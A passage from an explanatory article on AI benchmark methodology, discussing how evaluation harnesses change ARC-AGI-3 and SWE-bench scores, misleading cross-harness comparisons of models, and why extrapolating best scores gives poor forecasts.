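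The standard harness also may not measure the model alone. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning kept in the conversation, so discarding it removes something they learned to rely on. Part of Astra's 37-point gain may come from restoring the conditions it was trained in. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. ARC Prize now reports results from the two harnesses separately because they measure different things.

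Readers still have to compare scores that differ only in the model or only in the harness. Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, a difference of 92 points, although the first figure came from the Provider Adapter and the second from the standard harness. The Next Web later corrected its own coverage, pointing out that the like-for-like figures are 62.7% and 7.8%, a difference of 55 points. Banwait's headline comparison has a similar problem because both the model and the harness changed. Banwait's system scored 16.53 on the competition's hidden games, 13.7 times the 1.21 of an earlier winner, but it used a different harness and ran Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a newer model than the winner's Qwen 3.6 27B.

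### Results since September

By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed four more models scoring above 97%: Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and GPT-6.2 at 100.00%. Before adding these scores to a series, an evaluator has to check which harness produced each one. Fable 5.2's score is 35 points above Astra's score with the standard harness, but 2 points below Astra's score with a provider adapter. GPT-6.2's perfect score can't be placed on the log-odds scale.

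Smaller models released in the same autumn did far worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5.81%. Without scores for these models in both harnesses, we can't tell how much of the gap a better harness would close.

### Forecasting from best scores

A forecaster who extends a line through a benchmark's best scores assumes that models, harnesses and budgets will keep improving together as they did before. That assumption can fail badly, as it did on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that after Opus 4.6 set the record of 0.50%, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. A forecaster who extended a line through those three results would have predicted almost no progress, but the record passed 60% within six months.

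The scoring rule makes such a jump more likely. An agent that cuts its actions on a level from ten times the human number to five times raises its score only from 1% to 4%, but cutting them further to twice the human number raises it to 25%. A forecaster who tracked the number of actions might see steady improvement long before it showed in the score.

A jump that comes from the harness may not repeat either. OpenAI nearly tripled Sol's score on the public games by turning on two settings, but a developer can turn those on only once, so extrapolating from the jump would predict another that may have no cause. Other harness improvements may still be possible. In Rodionov's tests, a harness made for ARC-AGI-3 still beat a general one when both used Sol, and having a script handle restarts after a lost game closed roughly 34–60% of the gap between the harnesses across the configurations tested.

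It is therefore better to forecast the score in a fixed harness separately from the extra gain from the best harness, and to let that gain change over time. Pimpale and colleagues forecast a 33-point gap between low and high effort on SWE-bench Verified in January 2026. By then, Opus 4.5 had scored 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent, and the best public harness in Guo and colleagues' collection added less than a point. The harnesses weren't the same as those in the forecast, but the gap seems to have shrunk much faster than expected. The best harness had added 29 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score, and assuming the same gain over Opus 4.5's score in mini-SWE-agent would have produced an impossible forecast of 106%.
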